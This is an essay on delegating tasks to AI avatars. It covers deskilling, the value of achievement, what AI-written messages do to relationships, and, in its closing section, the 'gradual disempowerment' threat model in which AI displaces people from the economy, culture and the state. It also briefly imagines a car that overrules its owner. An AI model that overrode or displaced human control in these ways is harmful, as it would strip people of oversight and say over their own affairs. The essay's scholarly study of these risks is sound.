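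According to this reply, directing an avatar may create new occasions for judgment, contrary to the claim that avatars remove them. Ruth might get better at saying exactly what she wants, foreseeing how an instruction could go wrong, and spotting what a summary leaves out. These are the skills a supervisor needs, so the reply also applies to the claim about supervision. For example, many hospital managers run good wards even though they no longer nurse patients.

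But many of those managers worked as nurses first, and they still talk to staff and patients. Ruth would gain the new skills only if she spent time writing instructions and checking the results. Approving 40 requests a day wouldn't teach her much. *Practical Judgment* also admits there is no sure remedy if people always delegate the same skill first. That may well happen, since they have good reason to prioritize whichever system saves them the most thought.

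### The master and the guardian

Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion through Hegel. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel described a master who lives on a servant's work. The servant shapes things, and *Hegel on labor and freedom* (2019), following the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, interprets such labour as a way people create themselves, by making what they have imagined. The master only consumes the results and comes to depend on the servant's know-how. Coeckelbergh argued that the main problem with machines is that we remain masters and become vulnerable and alienated, rather than that machines will enslave us, as many people fear. He did not count supervising a machine as work, because the supervisor no longer acts directly on the world, but he did count repairing one, which involves know-how.

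Hegel's servant is a person who changes through his work. An avatar may not be, but the argument about Ruth doesn't require it, because it concerns only what the master loses. Coeckelbergh's *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero* (2015) considers whether the servants might instead be the programmers on whose know-how everyone else increasingly relies. In that case, Ruth depends on the people who built her avatar, and they can change it.

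Coeckelbergh also doubted the comparison, because it may suggest that people can't shape their own dependence and because it treats technology as external, although humans have always made and used tools. A farmer depends on her plough but is still in charge of her farm. His doubts count against the idea that dependence is itself a decline, but they don't answer Bainbridge, because the farmer can see whether the plough is cutting straight.

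In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes where the decline might end. He imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts entirely in their interests. Following its advice brings better results, so people rely on it more, and their own judgment weakens until choosing for themselves would make their lives worse. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable of managing them.

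Krook notes that Spears kept touring and performing complicated routines in those years. She had lost authority over her life but kept much of her ability, whereas Ruth could still dismiss her avatar but might lose the ability to manage without it. The comparison works better as a warning about what follows from deskilling, because overruling people looks more reasonable as their judgment gets worse.

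Krook considers the reply that outsourcing is often good, and cites a comparison in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers. He answers with the example of a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. But the owner's complaint is that the car overruled her. If it drove her there safely, she would lose only practice at driving, which she may not need in order to decide where to go.

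### Predictions that evidence could test

*TWCF Project Description*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, separates the theory behind moral deskilling, which philosophers can analyse, from its empirical claims, which psychologists can test by experiment. An experiment could test the argument's prediction that people who hand over a task will later do it worse unaided than people who kept doing it, though it could not show that Mill was right about the worth of people who choose for themselves. If Mill was right that all choices exercise the same powers, the judgment of people who delegate should also weaken in matters they never delegated.

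The claim about supervision needs a different test. Researchers could plant mistakes in an avatar's work, such as a rent £100 too high or a promise the person it represents would never make, and compare people who only review the work with people who still do some of it themselves. If Bainbridge's argument applies to avatars, the reviewers should miss more of the mistakes, and reviewers who never learned the task should miss the most. If the groups do equally well, the argument fails for that task, even if the reviewers have become worse at doing the task themselves.

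How much practice people need also matters. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving people some tasks that an AI would do more efficiently, to maintain their skills. If negotiating her own rent every second year kept Ruth able to judge the avatar's work, she could delegate a great deal without losing control of it. Some people may insist on practising anyway. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

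## The case that some things must be done in person to have their value

The operators who switched their plant to manual at night may have wanted to keep their skills, or they may just have liked running the plant. Some philosophers think a person can lose something by handing over an activity even if she keeps every skill it requires. Suppose Ruth's avatar makes exactly the choices she would have made and serves nobody else, and she practises often enough that her abilities never fade. She keeps her authorship, competence and influence, and gives up only participation.

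### The experience machine

The best-known argument that doing things matters in itself was originally about pleasure. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could make someone feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She would pick two years of experiences from a large library, forget that she was in the tank, and then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Other people could plug in too, so nobody outside would need her.

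Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into an experience machine for life, for three reasons. We want to act, as well as to feel as though we are acting. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make. According to Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*, Weijers (2014) found that 84% of participants were averse to plugging in. Some of that aversion may be dislike of change, since many people preferred to stay when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked them to imagine they were already in such a machine.

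An avatar is close to the reverse of the experience machine, which would give Ruth the feeling of writing a novel without producing one. If her avatar writes a novel for her, the book exists, strangers read it, and she knows that the avatar wrote it. Anyone who rejects the machine only because life in it is an illusion therefore has no reason to reject the avatar.

Nozick also briefly described a "result machine", which is much more like a perfect avatar than the experience machine is. It would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. He offered it to readers who thought the experience machine lacked only a way of making a difference. He found all these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us, and he suggested that we may want to do the living ourselves, in contact with reality. In 1974 he also asked why we want to do things rather than merely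 experience them, but he didn't answer. In 1989 he added that a connection with reality, which includes changing it and creating things ourselves, is valuable whether or not we desire it, but readers who don't already believe this may want a further reason.

Some people who disagree with Nozick about the tank could still agree with him about the avatar. The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) prefers to say that a sense of accomplishment, rather than accomplishment itself, makes a life go well. The tank could give Ruth that sense, but the avatar couldn't, because she would know she hadn't written the book. On a view like Kraut's, an equally good experience, such as a summer of walking in the hills, could make up for this, whereas on Nozick's she would still lack the accomplishment of having written a novel.

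It is also unclear what a perfect avatar should write. There may be a definite rent Ruth would have accepted, but novelists often find out what they think by writing, and four years of work on her novel would have changed her. The avatar might correctly predict the book she would have finished, but Ruth would then own a novel that reflects changes she never went through.

### Difficulty and competence

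Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) offers an answer to the question Nozick left open. It defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product, as Bradford summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016). The product needn't be worth anything. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, but the first people to climb it achieved something, and a passenger who arrives by helicopter has not. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm because it is difficult for him, but winning the lottery isn't one for anybody because it takes no competence.

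Von Kriegstein's (2016) *Review of Gwen Bradford* explains more exactly how Bradford measures difficulty and competence. Difficulty is how much intense effort the activity demands of the particular person. Competence is, roughly, the extent to which the person's beliefs about how her actions cause the product are both true and justified.

Bradford explains why difficulty can add value by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. She counts the will among these capacities, along with reason. Difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason, so an achievement is good for the person even when its product is useless. This would explain why an avatar can't achieve things on Ruth's behalf, since it can't exercise her will for her.

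Bradford also compares two novelists who wrote equally good books but had very different experiences of writing them. *The intrinsic value of achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) presents the comparison as support for the intuition that hard work and perseverance matter when we assess an outcome.

Von Kriegstein objects that, because Bradford's account puts so much weight on effort, an Olympic gold medal may be no more of an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour is for a child of eight or nine. People absorbed in a task may also work extremely hard without forcing themselves. These objections suggest that skill deserves more credit than Bradford gives it. They don't help Ruth, though, because Phelps still did his own swimming, and she used neither effort nor skill on her avatar's novel.

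### When credit fails to reach the person

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, built on Bradford's account to assess what automation does to work. They judge an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produced;
- whether her own actions played a significant part in producing it, other than by luck;
- what it cost her in effort, time, attention or stress;
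- whether she acted voluntarily.

No single factor determines whether something is an achievement. A man who ran a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something, and Danaher and Nyholm accept that Mozart may have composed a great opera with less effort than a lesser composer needed. An achievement gap opens when machines take over so much of an activity that people can no longer claim the achievements they once could.

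The opening example is Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. In 2016 he lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, and in 2019 he retired, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. AlphaGo's designers couldn't claim all of the achievement he had lost. They had built the program, but its winning moves weren't their achievement, because it had worked out its own strategies, which surprised them.

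Suppose Ruth has wanted for years to write a novel about a family that falls out over a house. One evening she asks her avatar for it, and by morning she has 90,000 words, which a publisher accepts and readers admire. The book is valuable, and she asked for it freely. But asking took no effort, and anyone could have made the same request, so she deserves hardly any credit for the novel. The avatar wrote exactly what she would have written, but that doesn't earn her more credit, just as a good likeness doesn't earn credit for the merchant who commissioned his portrait. She has authorship in the sense that the book expresses what she values, but she didn't write it.

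Ruth can deserve more or less credit for the novel. If she plans the plot, rejects four drafts, and rewrites the brother's chapters because he is too easy to forgive, a good deal of the novel is her achievement. Hard work doesn't guarantee credit, though. If the avatar plans the book and Ruth spends a year writing scenes to its instructions, she has worked much harder than she did on the night she merely asked, but the avatar made most of the creative decisions. Danaher and Nyholm make a similar point about warehouse workers who follow routes planned by an algorithm. They also compare people who maintain machines to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible without performing it. Ruth therefore doesn't earn credit for the novel when she contributes little, when her contribution takes little effort, or when she works hard on a minor part of it.

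### Losing one achievement and gaining another

An achievement gap in one area may not leave people with fewer achievements overall. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) gives the example of doctors who use AI to diagnose cancer. They lose the achievement of diagnosis, but a rural doctor may achieve something greater by saving patients she would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". In an "achievement swap", people use the time a machine saves them for other demanding tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced many difficult calculations, and that economists now spend far more time on the conceptual work of modelling, which is just as hard and more enjoyable.

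Ruth could benefit in both ways. If the avatar checked the bus timetables and house prices of 1987 for her, she might finish a novel she would otherwise have abandoned, as many people with full-time jobs abandon theirs. But Scripter accepts that something difficult must be left for the person to do. A woman who could cure any illness by tapping the patient with her finger would do enormous good, but curing people would not be an achievement for her. Scripter's reply is therefore persuasive about AI that takes over part of a task, but less so about a perfect avatar, which could also take over whatever Ruth turned to next.

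Danaher and Nyholm suggest several responses. Employers could emphasise other good things about work, such as companionship and the mastery of skills, or leave workers some distinctive part of the job, such as carving patterns on factory-made furniture. People could take more pride in what their teams achieve. They could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects. Danaher and Nyholm admit that this last response may fail if machines take over those activities too. The kind of agent Zuckerberg wants, which would work in every part of its user's life, might do that.

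### Games as a remedy

John Danaher welcomes the end of work. His *Automation and Utopia* (2019) describes work as a source of misery for most people and proposes a world in which they spend their time on games and virtual realities. But his *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that it would be naive to expect machines to take over only the jobs people dislike. Machines good enough to abolish work would probably also do much of the science and charity that people might have taken up in their free time. Even if the machines only helped, they could make things too easy and so "sever the connection" between what people do and the good that results.

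One solution would be to enhance people until they could keep up with machines. Danaher considers this uncertain to succeed, and thinks that success might draw people back into work. He prefers to leave useful tasks to machines and let people play.

Danaher takes his account of play from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978). According to Suits, people play a game when they pursue a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and accept those rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but accepts that she can't carry it there. Danaher adds that the game must serve no higher purpose, though the skills, friendships and disappointments it produces are real. He thinks players can have the satisfactions of a craftsperson without the economic pressures that distort most crafts.

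Games are a good example of something even a perfect avatar can't do for a person. If the avatar puts the ball in the hole for Ruth, she hasn't played golf at all. The same applies to her novel if her goal is to write one herself. She is then playing a game by Suits's definition, because she accepts an inefficient means for the sake of the activity.

Many novelists would dislike that description, and Suits foresaw why. In his utopia, machines do all the useful work. One man still builds houses and another does scientific research, although anyone can have a house or an answer on demand. Both are playing games, whether or not they realise it. The book ends with the fear that most people would feel life was not worth living if they learned that their work was only a game.

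### Purpose when there is a shortcut

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the most extreme form of this problem, a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs only "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", even self-improvement becomes pointless, because tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and AI could edit new knowledge into their brains. Ruth's avatar doesn't take her that far, because although it can write her novel, she still has to go running if she wants to be fit.

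In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He proposes "artificial purpose" as one replacement for these needs. People can choose a goal that includes a limit on how they may reach it, as golfers do. He thinks they can also have more natural purposes, which depend on what others want. If Ruth's niece wants a jumper that Ruth has knitted, only Ruth can satisfy her, however good a jumper the avatar could order. Traditions can work the same way, because robots performing a family's rituals would not be keeping up its tradition. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which we can't see while the sun is up.

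Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects that some of these purposes are gimmicks. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climb a real effect, but they would have invented the need in order to meet it. The review also doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much she would lift after two years' training, there might be little reason to hold the competition. Ruth's niece is a better example than the Everest pact because she wanted the jumper for its own sake, but few people have enough relatives who want such things from them to fill a life.

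Bostrom also replies that a meaningful life doesn't require producing anything good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it does, so he would find something missing in Bostrom's utopia. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good. Hammerton finds this plausible, but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories or show how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

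### Chosen and needed difficulty

People choose to do difficult things even when they don't have to. Bradford points to those who bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better, and argues that hobbies show what people consider worth doing for its own sake. Climbers still walk up mountains that have a road or railway to the top. If the value of achievement lies in exercising the will and reason, it shouldn't matter that the obstacle is optional.

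However, Danaher and Nyholm, drawing on work by Hannah Maslen and colleagues, hold that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A clerk who copied out a spreadsheet by hand would deserve no extra credit for it. This applies to Ruth if she only wants a novel about the quarrel to exist, but not if she wants to write one, because then the work is part of her goal.

Chosen difficulty is also easier to give up. A writer stuck on chapter eleven today has to solve the problem or abandon the book. Ruth could get her avatar to finish it just by asking, so she would have to decide not to ask every time she got stuck. Astral Codex Ten gives the most praise to Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where no technology would rescue climbers. A writer might similarly go to a cottage without internet. These measures can make the difficulty harder to escape, but they don't create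 a need for the result.

In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty argues that we need work partly because it binds communities together. A village that depends on its baker has a reason to care whether she is ill, which it would lack if she baked only for fun. Games such as football can bind people too, but teammates need each other only because they have agreed to play.

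### Aristocrats and retired people

Some people have already lived without having to work, so their lives are partial evidence about what such a life is like. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with Jane Austen. He seems happy enough, and few people would call his life worthless. Bertrand Russell went further, crediting the leisured classes with all the advances of civilisation, a claim Danaher considers elitist.

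Servants did much of what an avatar would do for aristocrats, whose lives show that people can be content while others handle their affairs. Their lives are weaker evidence that people can be content without being needed, because many aristocrats had estates to run and tenants who relied on them. Charles Darwin never had to earn a living, but his work was needed too. He spent eight years studying barnacles, which gave other naturalists answers they wanted and couldn't have looked up.

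Retired people are a closer comparison for most readers. Many of them enjoy life without a job, which counts against the idea that people need paid work to be happy. But others often still rely on them to look after grandchildren, run the allotment society or drive a neighbour to hospital. Many can also look back on a career in which people needed them. A fairer test would compare retired people whom others rely on with retired people of similar health and income whom nobody relies on. If both groups were equally satisfied with their lives, chosen activities would look like a good substitute for being needed. That result still wouldn't settle the matter for Nozick, who thought that a satisfying life could lack something important.

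Danaher begins his defence of games with the *hikikomori* of Japan, about half a million young people who have withdrawn from society and live at home with food and digital entertainment. He thinks they hint at how people might flourish without work, though he grants that many regard the condition as a serious mental health problem. They are poor evidence for either side because they have time and games but lack much of the company that Danaher also wants people to have.

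### Which tasks the argument covers

Ruth could accept all of this and still delegate some things. Bradford considers the objection that her account is absurd because it implies that washing clothes in a tub with a washboard would be an achievement. She replies that difficulty is only one value among many, and that people usually have better things to do, including more valuable achievements. Nozick also limited his objection to spending a whole life in the experience machine, and thought that a short visit might be harmless or even useful.

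The argument therefore gives Ruth little reason to negotiate her own rent, unless she enjoys haggling. It also doesn't imply that achievement should come before results that matter more. A decent researcher would let an avatar find a cure for a disease if it could do so two years sooner than the researcher could. The case for doing things in person is strongest where the result matters less than having achieved it oneself. No single list of such activities could apply to everyone, because some people enjoy what others consider a chore.

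Even for one person, it can be hard to tell which tasks she must do herself, because a valued pursuit often consists of tasks that don't seem valuable. Suppose Ruth's neighbour is proud of her garden. She loses almost nothing by having her avatar order the compost, and little more when it books a man to mow the lawn and then chooses the bulbs, since it knows her taste. After a few years she has exactly the garden she would have made, without doing any of the gardening. Owners of large houses have enjoyed gardens like this for centuries, though some also want credit for growing the plants.

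## What happens to relationships when avatars conduct them

If Ruth's neighbour has her garden planted for her, only the neighbour misses out on the gardening. But Ruth's apology also matters to her brother, who believes she wrote it herself. Her avatar may have chosen the same words she would have, but her brother may still not have the apology he thinks he has.

### Acts that lose value by proxy

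A message about when Ruth's train gets in only needs to be accurate. An apology should also show her brother that she has thought about what she did, regrets it, and was willing to face the discomfort of saying so. The avatar may have predicted correctly that she regrets the quarrel, but she hadn't thought about it that week and faced no discomfort.

*Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an experiment that simulated a meeting between a victim and an offender. Participants found the apology more sincere the more they thought the offender was suffering and taking responsibility, but how much empathy they saw in the offender made no significant difference. An avatar can't suffer on Ruth's behalf, though it can easily write empathetic sentences.

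If Ruth's avatar promises her brother that she will come for Christmas, she may be obliged to go, but he can't infer that she has decided to. A letter of condolence comforts a widow partly because someone stopped to think about her husband, and a letter from an avatar doesn't show that anyone did. A declaration of love sent by an avatar can be true if Ruth loves the man, but he would also want to know that she had chosen to tell him.

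The philosopher Evan Selinger objected on these grounds to BroApp, a phone app that sent automated daily texts to a user's girlfriend. His article *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths* (2014) says the app came with 12 ready-made messages and switched itself off in "no bro zones" such as her home, where a text from the man sitting beside her would have revealed the automation. The app may have been a parody, but its makers argued seriously that she would be happy because she would see her boyfriend as more engaged. In a passage that The Dish's *Fake Affection?* (2014) reprinted, Selinger replied that committing to someone means promising to try to notice what they need, and that scheduled texts only give the appearance of noticing.

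Danaher thinks not all such messages are deceptive. A man could dictate three affectionate texts on Monday, mean every word, and have his phone send them at random times that week. Danaher takes Selinger's point about attention at the moment of sending more seriously, so he would have people write some messages themselves. But even without a phone, people say "I love you" out of habit. Whether someone thinks about the other person at all probably matters more than when they do it. The man with the dictated texts at least thought about his partner on Monday, whereas Ruth never thought about her brother.

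In *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein (2024) argue on philosophical rather than experimental grounds that effort can produce care as well as reveal it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long illness shows his love for her, and may come to love her more by doing it. If effort only revealed care, Ruth could make up for the avatar's letter by showing her care in another way. But if effort also produces care, she may now care less about her brother than if she had struggled to write to him herself, even if her letter would have been identical to the avatar's.

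But the effort needn't be large. It takes two minutes to buy and sign a sympathy card, and a widow may keep it for years. *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), by Selinger and the law professor Brett Frischmann, suggests why even that effort might disappear. According to Stanford CIS's *Is technology re-engineering humanity?*, the book describes how websites make it so easy to accept their legal terms that people learn not to read them. Ruth might likewise learn not to read the letters to her family if she could approve each one with a tap.

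### When only the sender knows

Ruth's brother responds to the avatar's apology as he would to a real one. He spends an evening on his reply, tells her things about their mother that he has told nobody else, and forgives her. He wrongly believes that Ruth wrote the well-written message he received. She has given him nothing in return, and it is hard to see how she can accept his forgiveness. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing* (2016) sets out three conditions for taking responsibility for an outcome: a person must cause it, know what matters about it, and will it. Ruth seems not to meet these conditions for the apology, since she did little more than tell her avatar to keep up with the family.

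Her brother probably won't suspect anything. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or an application for a job as a nanny. They told one group that Alex had written the whole email, another that AI had generated all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about who or what had written it.

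Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness, which Zhu and Molnar combined into a standardised score. It averaged 0.39 when participants believed Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they believed AI had, a very large difference. Participants who had no information about who wrote it gave Alex 0.43, about the same as those who believed Alex had. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Their average guess was that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so. The answers date from November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since.

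A sender who uses an avatar secretly therefore gets full credit until the recipient finds out. If Ruth's brother mentions at Christmas what he told her about their mother, and she looks blank, he may start to wonder about every message she has sent him. Ruth may be unhappy too, as some people have been after sending messages scripted by AI.

### When the recipient knows too

Ruth could instead have the avatar say that it wrote the apology. Knowing this, her brother could decide how much to give in return. Experiments suggest he would value the message less, but not necessarily think badly of her.

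In the second experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Some read an apology from him after the event had gone badly. On a seven-point scale, they rated his warmth at 5.83 on average if the message had no label, and 4.75 if it was labelled as partly written with AI's help. For a message of thanks, the label lowered his average score from 5.59 to 4.76. But it made no significant difference when John bragged or blamed the participant, so disapproval of AI alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

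Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender. In their first experiment, participants thought a warm person was much more likely than a cold one to send the unlabelled apology, but thought either was about equally likely to send the labelled one. In the second, when asked why John had used AI, participants mostly suggested he needed help finding the words, was short of time, or was dealing with a sensitive subject. Only 9 of the 145 reasons concerned a lack of regard for the other person.

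Some recipients even welcome the help. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw a friend's or partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, though a few found it perfunctory. One woman almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. Her mother did this because she wanted to be closer to her daughter, which is nearly the opposite of what Ruth did. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned how much of a text AI had written complained about missing effort or agency in 103 responses. These reactions suggest that people mind the sender's lack of attention more than the use of AI.

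People also seem to mind AI-written messages less when they want something other than attention, such as a correct medical answer or assurance that they will get their money back. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, telling patients that AI rather than a person had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments in which people played games that required them to decide whether to trust each other with money. For the most part, they trusted partners who had openly used AI to write their messages as much as they trusted other partners.

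Most of this evidence concerns single messages, often from imaginary people. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) studied how clones might affect existing friendships in *Social Media Clones*. They held 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. Fourteen users considered eight imagined uses for a clone of themselves, such as commenting on friends' posts or turning down invitations. Six of them then recruited three friends each, who spent five minutes talking to a chatbot based on 100 of that user's messages. The friends knew it was a clone, and the six users later returned to read the conversations.

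Ten of the fourteen prospective owners liked the idea of a clone that made new contacts or kept up with old ones for them. But several of the friends said they would be displeased to interact with a clone, because they would still put in effort while the owner put in very little. One said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship.

Prospective owners also worried about their own agency. A clone might give opinions on subjects its owner knew nothing about, and some people expected to start behaving like their clones to seem consistent. Mistakes damaged trust as well. When a friend of one owner asked the clone for the worst film it had seen, it named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew the owner had never watched it. Better models might avoid that error, but they wouldn't remove the complaint about effort. The interviews, however, show only how people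 expect to feel about clones before living with them.

### When both sides send avatars

Suppose Ruth's brother has an avatar too. Her avatar apologises, his forgives her, and the siblings each find a note saying that they are reconciled. If both know about the arrangement, neither has deceived the other or done more than their share of the work. But he hasn't learned whether she is sorry, and she hasn't learned whether he has forgiven her, so they will still need to talk about it when they meet at Christmas.

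It is more plausible for two people's avatars to talk to each other before a relationship begins, because nobody owes much attention to a stranger. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in which people's digital twins talk to each other so that their owners can decide whom to meet. The app screens about 200 candidates by their profiles, has the user's twin talk with the twins of the best 20, and shows the user five people. Users give the system personal information instead of having these conversations themselves.

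Ye and colleagues tested the matching on 200 artificial profiles and used a separate AI model to score the results. Five candidates picked at random scored 2.21 out of 5 on average. Screening by profile raised this to 2.82, and adding the twins' conversations raised it to 3.08. The conversations added less than profile matching did. Nobody knows whether real people would have given similar scores.

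A pilot of Cognibit's predecessor, CogniPair, ran for 14 days with 20 people. Eight of them initiated 18 in-person meetings, six of which went badly, and four people never engaged with the app. The pilot had no control group, and its effect on loneliness was inconclusive. The app included a game that brought players together as they went out to capture territory, so the twins may have contributed little to the meetings. The game also made players' movements predictable, which was a privacy problem. Participants trusted the twins more when they could read the conversations, and some pursued people the system had scored poorly.

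### Shyness, quarrels and spare time

Three quarters of the people in the pilot came from anxiety support groups, so the results are a poor guide to the general public. But the makeup of the group also suggests whom avatars might help most. Someone who never approaches strangers may gain a lot from an avatar that finds one person worth meeting, even if some of the meetings are awkward.

The evidence is firmer for AI that only suggests what to say. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggested wording to people who were replying to someone in distress. Their replies expressed more empathy than a control group's, especially among people who had found empathy difficult, and the researchers saw no sign that participants relied too much on the tool. An avatar that sent the replies itself, though, might not help its owner in the same way.

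Avatars might also make quarrels less damaging. Khadpe and colleagues discuss work by Hohenstein and Jung, who found that when a conversation went badly, people blamed their partner less if they knew AI had helped with the messages. Hohenstein and Jung called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ruth and her brother might argue about money more safely with avatars between them. But knowing that an avatar was involved would also weaken an apology, and having a delegate might make it easier to lie.

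The simplest defence of avatars is that they save time people can spend together. If Ruth's avatar arranges dinner for six friends, she avoids forty messages and still has the dinner. But saved time doesn't always go to friends. People in the CogniPair pilot cut their time on conventional dating and social apps from 97 minutes a day to 14, but their total time on apps rose to 141 minutes because of the new one. They also walked about 50% farther each day, so they didn't spend all of that time sitting down.

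### Patience, company and sincerity in the long run

Critics also fear that people who get used to avatars will lose patience with one another. Ruth's avatar drops strangers who might bore her and never takes three days to answer. After years of this, she might find an old friend's rambling stories harder to bear. Such a change would be serious if, as *The Intercepted Self* holds, people become who they are through their relationships with parents, siblings, friends and colleagues. But the predicted loss of patience is conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to follow people for years and compare heavy users of avatars with similar people who write for themselves.

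The claim that people would meet less is also conjecture. An avatar could maintain a friendship so well that neither friend thought to visit, or it could arrange visits that the friends wouldn't have arranged themselves. Liu and colleagues speculate that clones would help people keep up with more acquaintances but could harm close relationships, where friends expect more time and effort. The CogniPair pilot doesn't settle the question because it had no control group to show how many of the 18 meetings would have happened anyway.

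The prediction that signs of sincerity will lose their value has more support. A handwritten apology is convincing partly because it takes time, and people who aren't sorry seldom bother to write one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, whose work Zhu and Molnar discuss, use the term "mental proofs" for actions that let others infer what someone thinks or feels. If an avatar can produce a moving apology with no effort from the sender, the apology is weak evidence that the sender is sorry.

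Zhu and Molnar's experiment shows how this could affect people who write their own messages. They assume that a reader who doesn't know whether a person or AI wrote a message averages the impressions she would form of the sender in each case, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Participants who knew the email could have been written by either gave Alex an average rating of 0.13, which implies they thought there was about a 19% chance that AI had written it. If they had put the chance at 50%, the same calculation would give a rating of about −0.28, even if Alex had written every word.

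This hadn't happened by late 2024, when participants who received no information showed no suspicion. It may never happen to that extent, because people might come to think better of AI messages as they become normal. But if suspicion does spread, Ruth's brother couldn't tell whether she had written to him herself, so she might have to visit him to avoid it.

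## The case that sensible individual choices weaken people collectively

If people grow suspicious of letters, Ruth's letter to her brother will mean less to him because of how strangers have used their avatars. Something similar happened at the rota meeting, where other people's avatars had settled the outcome in advance. In both cases, the people who sent avatars acted sensibly, because they saved time or got a better result, but much of the harm fell on others.

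Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose influence like this. They describe companies, audiences and governments replacing people with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until people have little say over the economy, culture or the state. This process is slower than the sudden machine takeover in most scenarios of AI catastrophe, and it doesn't require any machine to seek power.

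### What institutions need from people

The argument starts from the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that large institutions now serve people fairly well, in the sense that they produce much of what people want, whether or not they are just. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without people. A hospital needs nurses, so it has to pay them and listen when they object to working Sunday nights. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, and one that needs soldiers and clerks can't easily give orders that most of them would refuse to carry out. This second protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

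AI that does the work more cheaply removes the second protection and weakens the first. People who earn less have less to spend, so businesses pay less attention to what they want. Voters can't easily judge laws that AI systems draft and apply. AI would also help institutions pursue the harmful aims they already have, for example by helping a betting company find the addicts it profits from.

People would first lose wages, and then their say in economic decisions. A company that waits for human managers to approve its choices will tend to lose business to one that doesn't, so even owners who want to keep people involved have a reason not to.

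Culture has had a different safeguard because songs, customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. But AI systems can make and spread culture without depending on anyone's survival. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point, though it criticises most of the hypothesis.

A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and used AI for its offices and its army, would need its citizens much less. Political scientists have long worried about oil states for a similar reason. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly predicts that capital, resources and control over AI will become far more important than people, and that powerful actors will then have reasons to abandon the modern social contract.

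A loss in one of these domains speeds up losses in the others. Companies that grow rich on AI can lobby for laws that let them replace more people. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to see that replacement as good. A government could respond by taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state was losing its reasons to listen to them.

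*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside government. Human deliberation looks slow, so officials hand more of it to AI. People then get less practice at deliberating and eventually can't challenge the AI's decisions, even though they can still vote. This applies the argument about supervising without practice to a whole public.

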